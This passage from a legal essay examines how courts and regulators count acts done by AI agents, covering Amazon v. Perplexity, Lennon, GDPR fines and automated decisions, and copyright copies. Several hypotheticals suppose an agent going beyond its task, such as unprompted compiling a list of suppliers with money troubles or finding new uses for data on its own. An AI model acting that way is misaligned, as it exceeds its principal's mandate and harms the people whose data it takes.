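Lawson didn't say how many offences Weiss would have committed if the allegations are true. He followed earlier decisions that mostly let prosecutors choose whether to charge separate offences or a scheme. At this stage, what counts as one offence therefore depends more on what the government chooses to prove than on what an access is.

Weiss has not been convicted. The court entered a plea of not guilty for him in March 2025. Komer (2026), in *Ex-Michigan coach hacking case*, reported on 2 July that a judge had thrown out some of the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's page of updates for victims, *U.S v. Matthew Weiss* (2025), listed a trial date of 22 September 2026 when the department last revised it in April. There seem to be no reports of a trial, a changed plea or a verdict as of early December.

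### Did the company consent to each email?

Weiss wanted the court to separate the intrusions so that he would know which ones he had to answer, while David Lennon wanted an English court to consider his emails separately because each looked lawful on its own. According to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), Lennon was 16 when an insurance company, Domestic and General, dismissed him after three months. In January 2004 he downloaded a program called Avalanche, set it to "mail until stopped", and used it to send emails to the company. Most of them appeared to come from its human resources manager, and each was copied to other employees when it arrived.

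The court says in its judgment that the company's servers received about 5 million emails, but elsewhere refers to the "half million emails" that Lennon sent. It doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the smaller figure leaves out the copies, since each email went to a list of employees. The decision didn't depend on which number was right.

The law at the time made it an offence to do any act that caused an unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, if the person intended to impair the computer and knew that the modification was unauthorised. Both sides accepted that an arriving email modifies a server, because it adds data. Lennon's lawyer argued that the modification was authorised because the servers existed to receive email, so the company had consented to each message and therefore to all of them. The youth court dismissed the charge, and the prosecution appealed.

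Mr Justice Jack agreed that anyone who runs an email server normally consents to receiving email, much as a householder consents to visitors walking up the path. But a householder doesn't consent to having the letter box "choked with rubbish", and the company didn't consent to emails meant to disrupt its system. Lennon's conduct had to "be considered as a whole", not email by email. He had the same purpose from the beginning, and he set off all the emails by starting Avalanche once.

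An American court could reach a similar result, but probably not by relying on access. *Van Buren* made a person's purpose irrelevant to whether they exceeded their authorised access. The same Act separately forbids sending a program, information or commands to a computer in order to damage it, and "damage" includes making a system less available. Under that provision, the number of emails would matter because of its effect on the servers.

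Lennon's lawyer also made an argument about legal certainty. If the first few emails were lawful and the number eventually made them unlawful, there had to be a threshold, and no one could identify it in advance. The lawyer argued that a conviction would therefore breach Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law.

Jack answered that there was no such point in this case, because Lennon's purpose made even the first email unauthorised. He added that he would have rejected the argument anyway, but he didn't say why. His answer covers someone who sets out to cause disruption, but not someone who sends far too much without meaning harm, for example because their program keeps resending a message when it never receives confirmation.

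Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, came closer to dealing with that problem. In his view, a company may be taken to accept emails that it merely doesn't want, but not so many emails, arriving so fast, that its server probably can't cope. This limit depends on the server's capacity, so it isn't a fixed number of emails, and an outsider may not know how much a server can take. The offence requires intent and knowledge, so someone who overwhelms a server by honest mistake has not committed it.

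In 2006, the High Court sent the case back to the youth court to decide whether Lennon had known that the emails were unauthorised. Jack suggested considering what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company whether he could start Avalanche. Parliament has since rewritten the provision, and an "act" under it now includes a series of acts.

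## Who performs the access when an AI agent visits a website?

Nobody doubted that the emails in the *Lennon* case were Lennon's. He started the program himself, and whoever wrote it took no further part. But the company that runs an AI agent usually stays involved, because the model runs on the company's servers and chooses each step while the user waits. So either the user or the company could count as the one who acts.

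Permissions and limits apply to particular people or companies, so counting acts under a rule requires knowing who performed them. Suppose a shop allows each visitor 100 logins, and 10,000 shoppers each use the same company's agent to log in once to their own account. If the shoppers perform the logins, each has logged in once and is well within the limit. If the company performs them, it has logged in to other people's accounts 10,000 times, which is 100 times the limit. The company might also need the shop's permission, which the shoppers already have.

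### How Perplexity's assistant shops on Amazon

An American appeals court had to choose between these descriptions in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, with an agent called the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find and buy something through their own password-protected Amazon account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's description in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. On the evidence the court had, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly.

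Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity chose not to have Comet signal when an agent was active. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, then sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

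Besides objecting to the missing label, Amazon (2025) complained in a letter sent shortly before the lawsuit that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for the security of that data. Amazon also thought the Assistant gave customers a worse service, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept that a restaurant may refuse to take part.

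On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that Chesney thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The injunction would have taken effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

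### Two permissions in the Facebook case

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social network, and people gave it their Facebook logins so it could use their accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

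The court compared this to a safe deposit box, where the owner's permission to open the box doesn't override the bank's right to decide who comes in. The owner may lend a friend the key, but if the friend turns up at the bank with a shotgun, the bank can throw the friend out and ban them from returning.

If Perplexity is in the same position as Power, Amazon has a strong case, since it had refused permission clearly and repeatedly. But the comparison assumes that Perplexity is the one accessing Amazon's site. Perplexity answered that its customers visit Amazon themselves, using Comet much as they might use Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari, unlike Comet, doesn't receive instructions from servers about where to click.

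### The user gets in, with a tool

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and vacated the injunction. The court understood "access" as gaining entry to a computer, and held that the user gains entry to Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, calls this a question of first impression, meaning earlier decisions hadn't settled it.

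The court gave two main reasons. The first was that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, so the court classed it as a tool. That rules out the software as the accessor but not Perplexity, because the Act applies to companies. Ruling out Perplexity therefore depended mostly on the second reason. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but in the court's view these activities didn't by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers.

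The court didn't overrule *Power Ventures*. It pointed out that the earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and had mostly analysed authorisation. A company needs the two permissions only if it is the one gaining access. The decision leaves later courts to work out what made Power the one gaining access.

The judges also applied lenity, the principle that had helped the defendant in *Bell*. On Amazon's reading, a shopper who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of conspiring to commit a federal crime or helping someone commit one. The judges reached the same result under the Californian law, although that law is broader and also covers a person who causes an access (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Californian result is harder to accept, because Perplexity's instructions surely help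 to cause the visits to Amazon's pages, even if the user's request causes them too.

The holding covers only the meaning of "access" in the Act, as applied to the Assistant's use of Amazon.com on the evidence so far. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law, which lets people sue for civil wrongs. It also didn't decide whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would gain entry. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

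Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that those servers played a larger part than the judges believed, it could ask for a decision on the question of control, which the judges left open. There seem to be no reports of a further ruling as of early December.

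That weekend Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. In a popup, Amazon told Muse's users that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions its customers had agreed to. Relying on those conditions fits the August decision fairly well, because if the customer gains the access, the customer's contract is the natural place to look for limits on how they do it.

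Customers may not welcome that. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and hosts the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He worries that people could face serious legal claims by accident if they had to check every site's rules before visiting it. But he thinks Amazon made its wishes very clear, and asks why the law shouldn't support those wishes.

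### Why the location of the software is a poor test

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends heavily on which computer contacts Amazon. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that this reasoning won't work for long, because agents are moving off their users' computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. A shopper could give it the same instruction, for the same account and product, and the requests would reach Amazon from OpenAI's virtual computer. OpenAI might then be the accessor under the panel's reasoning, and it would need Amazon's permission under *Power Ventures*.

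It is hard to see why this should decide whether someone has broken a hacking law, since the shopper wants the same thing and Amazon's servers do the same work either way. Companies can also design their agents to suit the test. For example, a provider could send every request through its customers' browsers and still choose every click.

Location has the advantage that engineers can often establish it from network records, whereas control is a matter of degree. Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping, for instance by passing their requests through its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much help a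 provider gives, and to shift responsibility to the provider at some point that nobody has yet defined. That could make the decisions consistent, but it would also make outcomes unpredictable and lawsuits expensive.

### Asking whose errand it is

Wu instead proposes that if an agent is carrying out its user's instructions, courts should presume that the agent's provider has the user's authorisation, wherever the software runs. The site could rebut this presumption by showing that the provider used a particular access for its own purposes.

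The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employer is responsible for what a servant does on an errand, but not on what an English court called a "frolic of his own" in *Joel v. Morison* (1834). Wu also draws on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that a site which gives someone an account also gives rights to that person's agents, though these are narrower than the account holder's and cover only what the task requires.

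The two tests agree about the Assistant but come apart elsewhere:

| What happens | Accessor by location | Accessor under Wu's test |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser buys batteries on instructions from the provider | User | User |
| A browser on the provider's machine buys the same batteries | Possibly the provider | User |
| The user's browser buys the batteries, then collects prices for the provider's own business | User | User for the purchase, provider for the prices |

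The third row shows the main advantage of Wu's test. A provider shouldn't be able to run its own project through a customer's account and avoid responsibility because the requests came from the customer's laptop. Perplexity did not do this, on the facts in Chesney's order. She found that the Assistant sent data to Perplexity's servers to carry out the user's tasks.

Wu doesn't think the evasion of Amazon's barrier changes this. The barrier blocked a type of software but left the customers' passwords valid, so Wu sees it as a rule about how customers may visit. Wu compares it with *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools to download files for Oracle's licensees. Oracle's terms prohibited that method, but the Ninth Circuit found no breach of California's computer law because the licensees were generally allowed to take the files. Wu acknowledges that this argument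 is less secure under the federal Act, since the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* left open what kinds of barrier count as a closed gate.

Wu's exception is also in some tension with *Van Buren*, because it depends on the provider's purpose and *Van Buren* made a person's purpose irrelevant. Wu could reply that Van Buren had his own right to use the police database, whereas a provider only borrows its customer's right and can go beyond what the customer lent. This distinction seems sound in principle, but courts would have to examine motives that *Van Buren* mostly let them ignore.

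A single access can also serve two purposes. Suppose the Assistant buys the batteries and its provider keeps the screenshots to train a new model. Amazon receives no extra requests, so there is no separate visit to attribute to the provider. Training goes beyond what the purchase required, so Wu's exception seems to apply, but the Assistant was still making the purchase for the customer. One login would then have two actors, and a court would have to decide whether to count it against one or both.

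Amazon would also struggle to prove what an agent was doing. An agent that opens three years of past orders may be finding out how much the customer spent on books, at the customer's request, or gathering data for its provider. Wu answers that a site can examine the requests it receives and get the rest through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over evidence. But discovery helps only after the site has sued. Courts applying California's privacy law have had a similar difficulty with vendors that record conversations for a business. Some ask whether the vendor used the recordings for itself, and others ask only whether it could have. Whether it could have is easier to answer, but that test would count against any provider whose terms give it broad rights over customers' data, as Amazon says Perplexity's do.

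Amazon's best argument is that a customer can't give away rights over Amazon's computers. Wu agrees that sites have real interests in security and preventing fraud, but would protect those interests through contracts, technical blocks and the power to close accounts. Nothing in the court record suggests that Amazon has closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' sites. Requiring agents to identify themselves would still be reasonable, and Amazon could accept that rule both as a shop and as a provider of agents. Making it a federal crime to ignore a shop's refusal is much harder to justify.

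### Which AI did it?

The courts in *Perplexity* could choose between a customer and a company. It is easy to tell one customer or company from another, but not one AI agent from another. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the question of which AI is responsible when one causes harm. A person has one body, which is in one place at a time and which the police can find, whereas an AI system can copy itself, split, merge with others or disappear when its task ends.

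The obvious ways to count agents all have problems. If each model is one agent, millions of strangers who use the same model share an agent, including a buyer and a seller bargaining with each other. If each running copy is one agent, a single job may involve hundreds of agents, most of which exist for a few minutes. Counting by task avoids this, but tasks can divide and combine as easily as copies.

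Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identification for AIs. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a human principal, so that the law can hold that person responsible. *Perplexity* was a dispute about thin identification. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into distinct units that last over time and have coherent goals. They think the law will also need thick identification, because an AI may do things that its principal neither wanted nor could have prevented. In such cases, a penalty can deter future harm only if it falls on something that will still exist and has a reason to avoid the penalty.

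They propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which AIs would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The link between an A-corp and its human owners would provide thin identification. Thick identification would depend on incentives. An AI that controls an A-corp's money has a reason to keep it from AIs with different goals, which would spend it on something else. They therefore expect AIs to sort themselves into groups with shared goals, and the law could treat each group as one actor without settling what an individual AI is.

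The A-corp is less strange than it sounds, because the law already treats a company as one seller however many clerks it employs. But it assumes that AIs have lasting goals, care about keeping resources for those goals, and can recognise other AIs that share them. An agent that buys batteries and then stops may have no such goals, and for agents like that, thin identification is probably all the law needs. An owner could also put very little money into an A-corp and leave its victims with nothing to collect, unless the law required insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Giving AI systems control of property would also increase their power, which is a serious danger if their goals turn out to be harmful.

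### What "100 per agent" would mean

Suppose a shop allows 100 price checks per agent per day. An agent makes 90 and then splits into two copies. The number of checks still available depends on how the shop treats the copies:

| Treatment of the two copies | Most checks possible that day |
|---|---|
| Each copy starts again from zero | 90 + 100 + 100 = 290 |
| Each copy inherits the 90 checks already made | 90 + 10 + 10 = 110 |
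| The copies share the ten checks that remain | 90 + 10 = 100 |

The second treatment is almost as strict as the third here only because the agent split late. If it had split into 50 copies before its first check, each would have inherited a count of zero, and together they could have made 5,000 checks. Sharing the remainder keeps the total at 100 no matter when the agent splits, but the shop is then limiting the copies as a group.

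Merging agents also causes problems. If the limit is 100 checks and two agents that have each made 60 merge, adding their counts gives 120, which exceeds the limit even though neither agent did. Keeping only one count of 60 allows another 40 checks, for a total of 160.

A limit per principal avoids these puzzles, because a customer is still one customer however many copies work for them. A limit per A-corp would do the same only if A-corps were expensive to create. Otherwise, an owner who wanted 5,000 checks could register 50 A-corps. Either way, the shop has to know whom an agent represents, so it has good reason to want agents to identify themselves. Wu reports that payment networks have begun to verify that an agent has its customer's authority, and a shop could use the same kind of proof to decide whose limit applies. It would still need a rule for agents with several principals. An agent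 that looks up one price for the 500 members of a buyers' club makes one check, which the shop could count against the club, one member or all 500.

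## What does data protection law count?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A firm that uses an AI agent to send its mailing is therefore still responsible for the mailing, so identifying who acted is usually easier than in *Perplexity*. Counting the acts is harder because the GDPR has no single unit of count. Some of its rules apply to operations, and others to purposes, decisions, requests or groups of linked operations.

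### Operations and purposes

Article 4(2) defines "processing" as any operation or set of operations on personal data, such as collecting, storing, consulting, combining or erasing it. The same conduct can therefore count as one processing or many. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats a set of operations as one processing in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft describes scraping web pages in bulk to train AI models as "a large-scale processing activity", although a scraper may repeat its operations on millions of pages.

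The number of operations matters very little under the GDPR. The definition of processing determines whether the regulation applies, and one operation is enough to meet it. The GDPR also doesn't set fines or damages per operation, unlike an Illinois law on biometric data that sets damages for each violation.

Much more depends on purposes. Under Article 5, a controller must collect data for specified purposes and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Consent is also given for specific purposes. A customer who agrees to a shop's weekly newsletter gives one consent, not 52 a year, but that consent doesn't allow the shop to sell the customer's address.

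The table applies the main units to the firm whose agent told 400 suppliers about a new address. It assumes that the firm's contact at each supplier is a named person, since a company's own name and address are not personal data.

| Rule | Unit of count | Number in the suppliers run |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of processing, Article 4(2) | Operation or set of operations | 1 set, or at least 430 operations |
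| Purpose limitation and consent | Purpose | 1 |
| Cap on fines, Article 83(3) | Same or linked processing operations | 1 group |
| Automated decisions, Article 22 | Decision with a serious effect on a person | 0 |
| Excessive requests, Article 12(5) | Request from a person about their own data | 0 |

### One infringement or several?

For the more serious infringements, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a controller breaks several provisions through "the same or linked processing operations", Article 83(3) caps the total fine at the maximum for the gravest infringement. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would therefore face at most €40 million for two such infringements in linked operations. If the operations were not linked, it could face two fines of up to €40 million each. *Calculation of fines under the GDPR*,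 by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, confirms that separate fines can together exceed the single maximum.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2022), which the Board finalised in 2023, explain how to tell the two situations apart. This is the first of five steps in setting a fine, and CEDPO's *Summary of EDPB Draft Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines* notes that the Board doesn't want anyone to treat the method as an automatic calculation. An authority proceeds roughly as follows:

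1. It decides whether the facts amount to one course of conduct or several. According to the law firm Orrick's *EDPB Releases New Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines* (2022), operations are linked if a "unitary will" carries them out and they are so close in context, place and time that they form one coherent conduct.
2. If there are several courses of conduct, it sets a separate fine for each.
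3. If there is only one, it checks which provisions the conduct broke. Sometimes one provision displaces another, for example because it deals with the same wrong more specifically.
4. If several infringements remain, the fine can reflect all of them, up to the maximum for the gravest.

The first step closely resembles the German doctrine under which a series of punches can be one act. In one of the Board's examples, a bank obtains someone's credit report and stores it, which is two operations but one conduct. In another, a company sends marketing emails in several waves during one day without any legal basis. It breaks the same provision many times, but the Board treats this as one unitary act. Article 83(3) mentions only the breach of "several provisions", but the Board thought it would be unfair to treat someone who repeatedly breaks one provision more harshly than someone who breaks several.

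Telling suppliers a new address is almost certainly lawful. But suppose the firm has its agent add an advertisement to the message, without a legal basis for using the contacts' details to advertise and without ever having told them it would. The firm decided on the mailing once, and the agent carried it out in one afternoon from one list, so this is one course of conduct. It broke two provisions, one on legal basis and one on information, and neither displaces the other. The firm's total fine is therefore subject to one maximum, however many messages the agent sent and however many copies of itself it used. The number of recipients, 400, still matters because authorities must consider how many people an infringement affected when they judge its seriousness. The 20 resent messages should make no difference, since they went only to people already on the list.

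If the firm tells the agent a month later to rate the self-employed suppliers by how promptly they deliver, that is a new decision with a different aim, and an authority could fine it separately. The answer is less clear if the agent comes across the suppliers' payment histories during the mailing and, unprompted, saves a list of the ones with money troubles. This happens within the same few minutes and on the same servers as the mailing, but the guidelines seem to refer to the firm's will, which covered only the mailing.

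Closeness in time was useful evidence that acts were linked when an office needed weeks to do three unrelated jobs. An agent can do all three in ten minutes, so an authority would have to rely more on context, of which the purpose is probably the most informative part. The guidelines support this, since Orrick reports that the Board wants authorities to be cautious about finding a link. For a small firm, whether the acts are linked would rarely change the fine, which would be far below €20 million either way.

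### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Applying the rule requires identifying the decision, which was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

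SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. After receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a bank refused a loan to a person the Court calls OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency described its method in outline but kept the weighting of the factors secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the bank would have had to give OQ an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to give one. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* points out that the Court didn't define "decision". The Court relied partly on an example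 in the GDPR's preamble, the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The number of decisions SCHUFA makes therefore depends on what other companies do. Suppose it produces 1,000 scores, of which 600 go to lenders who almost always follow them and 400 go to lenders who give them little weight. Under the Court's test, SCHUFA has made 600 automated decisions, even though it did the same calculation every time.

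The ruling matters for agents because a run often contains many small judgments that lead to a later one. A firm might have an agent rank its self-employed suppliers by credit risk, then have an employee choose which of them must pay in advance. If the employee simply follows the ranking, the ranking may already be the decision under Article 22, even though the employee signs off on it. Most of what agents do is much less serious. For example, the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, doesn't regard an agent's selection of events for employees based on their declared interests as an automated decision under Article 22.

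### How many requests are too many?

People can ask a controller for a copy of their data and complain to a data protection authority if they think someone has broken the rules. Article 12(5) lets a controller charge a fee or refuse if requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, "in particular because of their repetitive character". Article 57(4) gives authorities a similar power.

The Austrian authority used that power against a man who had made 77 similar complaints about different controllers in 20 months and kept phoning with more requests. The campaign group noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) alleges that the authority allowed each person two complaints a month. This man averaged nearly four a month.

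In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), case C-416/23, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person's complaints to a data protection authority are not excessive merely because there are many of them. The authority must establish an abusive intention from all the circumstances, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments* (2026). This is sensible, because a person wronged by 77 companies has 77 genuine complaints. EU law does use a fixed number in at least one related field, access to bank data.

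In March 2026, the Court applied the same reasoning to a single request. A man had signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, then asked for a copy of his data 13 days later and demanded compensation when the company refused. The Court held that even a first request can be excessive. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR* explains the Court's reasoning that "excessive" describes the quality of a request as well as the quantity, and that repetition is only an example. A request is abusive if the person makes it only to create grounds for a claim and not to check how a company uses their data. The number of requests can still be evidence of this. According to Bion's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*, a court may consider that someone has sent requests to various controllers and followed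 them with demands for compensation.

The two rulings work reasonably well for requests that agents send. Someone could tell an agent to find every company that holds their data and ask each for a copy, and all 300 requests could be sincere. But, as with the firm's 400 messages, a high number would no longer be evidence of persistence, so authorities would have to look for other signs of intention while handling far more requests.

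AI tools may already be increasing the number of complaints that data protection regulators receive. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. The EDPS linked the rise to people's growing use of automated and AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Many of the complaints concerned private companies and national authorities, which the EDPS doesn't supervise.

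### Where an agent strains the units

An agent chooses many of its own steps, so the controller may not know beforehand which operations the agent will perform. The EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) warns that it may be hard to determine in advance what data an agent will gather and for what purposes, and that the agent might find new uses for the data by itself. This could make it hard for controllers to tell people about those purposes when they collect the data, as the law requires.

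*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) gives the fullest response. It treats an agent as a means of processing data, never as a purpose in itself. In its main example, an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates and the weather, and buys the tickets. An office assistant or a travel agency would do the same job with the same data. The AEPD therefore recommends analysing the task as if people were doing it, and then looking separately at any processing the agent adds, such as sending the employee's details to an outside company that runs the model. If the agent adds none, the controller needs no new legal basis.

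Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) puts more weight on the second part, and advises that adding an agent will often change the processing enough to require a new assessment. That is probably right for most agents in use today. When an agent books a hotel room, the purpose stays the same, but more companies may see the booking.

Combining data from several tools creates another difficulty. Suppose a supplier's automatic reply mentions a hospital and the calendar shows three cancelled meetings. An agent that reads both may conclude that the supplier's contact is seriously ill, although no tool call retrieved a medical record. The GDPR lists "combination" in Article 4(2), so putting the two facts together is an operation in its own right. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies a British version of the GDPR that is still very similar. *Data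 protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, warns that an agent may infer sensitive information while pursuing an unrelated goal. The organisation using the agent would then need to meet the stricter conditions for using health data, possibly without knowing it had any.

Memory causes problems because it outlasts the run. Once the agent has messaged all the suppliers, the firm's purpose is complete, but if the 400 contacts stay in the agent's memory, the firm is still storing personal data, which counts as processing. The AEPD suggests dividing an agent's memory by processing activity, case and user, so that details from one customer's complaint don't appear in another's.

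The same guidance applies data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data it needs, to each operation as well as to the processing as a whole. For example, an agent answering an email needs the recipient's name to send the message but not to check the grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it. The AEPD also warns that a controller may breach the rule if it doesn't control how many accesses an agent can make. It is particularly worried about research agents that go through hundreds of websites and assemble a detailed report on one person. It doesn't propose a maximum number of accesses, which would be hard to justify because a single page can contain more personal information than a hundred others.

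### Does a purpose limit an agent?

Much of this guidance relies on purposes where other rules rely on counting. There is a good case for this, because a purpose stays the same when an agent splits, retries or writes a script. The EDPS describes a medical system in which one agent reads scans, another fetches patient records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth coordinates the others. All four share the purpose of diagnosing the patient, and adding a fifth wouldn't entitle the hospital to do anything more with the patient's data.

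A rule about purposes also covers misuse that a count would miss. A rule that limited searches to police purposes would have covered what Van Buren did wrong with his single search. On 4 December 2026, the *Statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied similar reasoning to agents that read people's private messages. The regulator considers it a breach of the GDPR to train AI models on those messages, and companies have promised not to do it. An agent may need to read a message to answer it, but training a model on that message is a second purpose, even though it requires no further access to the inbox. Webber argues in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* that purpose and data minimisation are the most important guardrails for agents.

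The case against starts from how people instruct agents. An employee might type "keep our suppliers happy", which could cover sending an address notice, sending birthday greetings, monitoring the suppliers' social media and keeping a file on who complains most. The ICO observes that language models let people describe tasks much less specifically than programmers had to, and it lists organisations setting purposes too broadly among the new risks of agents. A purpose as broad as the employee's is probably unlawful, since European regulators said in 2013 that even "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague. But no regulator sees the prompt, and the agent interprets it within seconds.

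Even a precise purpose is difficult to check from outside. An agent that opens a supplier's payment record to confirm an address makes the same request as one that opens it to judge the supplier's finances, so the request log may look identical in both cases. If an agent makes thousands of tool calls, nobody will ask what each one was for.

These objections to using a prompt as the statement of purpose are strong but not decisive. The firm can write down its purpose before the run and then work out what data that purpose requires. Telling suppliers about a new address, for example, requires only their names and email addresses. If the agent has no access to payment histories and keeps nothing afterwards, it can't compile a list of suppliers with money troubles, however it interprets its instructions. The ICO similarly says organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information just because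 it might be useful later.

This is much harder for a general assistant, because no one can list in advance everything it will need. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted wanted users to choose at the start what an agent can see, and perhaps to allow more once it has proved reliable. Others preferred to give it broad access from the beginning, because an agent that knows more about its user does better work. The ICO says it is unclear what technical measures could let such agents achieve their goals while using only the data they need.

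## What happens when every machine-made copy or message is counted?

European data protection law mostly avoids counting operations. This is harder for copyright law, because its central right is the right to make copies and computers make copies constantly. Courts and legislators have kept the numbers manageable by ignoring very brief copies and by setting damages per work rather than per copy. Two American laws, on automated phone calls and on fingerprints, instead set damages for every act, and the totals ranged from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

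### Why using a digital work copies it

If every machine-made copy counted, someone reading an e-book might make a dozen copies before finishing the first page. Reading a paper book makes none, but to display an e-book, a computer copies the file from its disk into its working memory. If the book is on a website, every machine that relays it also holds the data briefly, and the browser usually keeps a copy on the disk, called a cache, in case the reader comes back.

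US law requires a copy to be "fixed", which means stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that a program in working memory met this definition, even though it disappears when the power goes off. Peak repaired computers made by MAI. When Peak's technicians switched on a customer's machine, MAI's software loaded into memory. According to the treatise Digital Law Online, the court found this copy stable enough because Peak could then read the system's error log and diagnose the fault. The customers had licences to use the software but Peak didn't, so Peak infringed MAI's copyright by turning on the computer.

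Congress reversed that result in 1998 with an exception for repairs. But as Seltzer points out in *Content, Sharing, Copyright*, it didn't address whether copies in memory count as copies.

### How long does a copy have to last?

The cable company Cablevision planned a digital video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's computers. In *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, Eric Goldman explains that the system sent part of the broadcast feed to a buffer, which held the data for no more than 1.2 seconds while the system checked whether any customer wanted to record the programme. An hour of television would pass through the buffer in at least 3,000 pieces, even if nobody recorded anything.

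In *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the buffered data was not a copy. A work must be embodied in a medium and remain there for more than a transitory period, the court says in a passage quoted by Stanford CIS (2008). The buffer failed the second requirement. The court thought *MAI* was consistent with this, because nobody in that case had disputed how long the software stayed in memory. It didn't set a minimum number of seconds, so a court could decide either way about a copy that lasts for a minute. The law firm Fenwick observes in its *Copyright Alert Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* that a ruling against buffers could have made a wide range of technologies look infringing.

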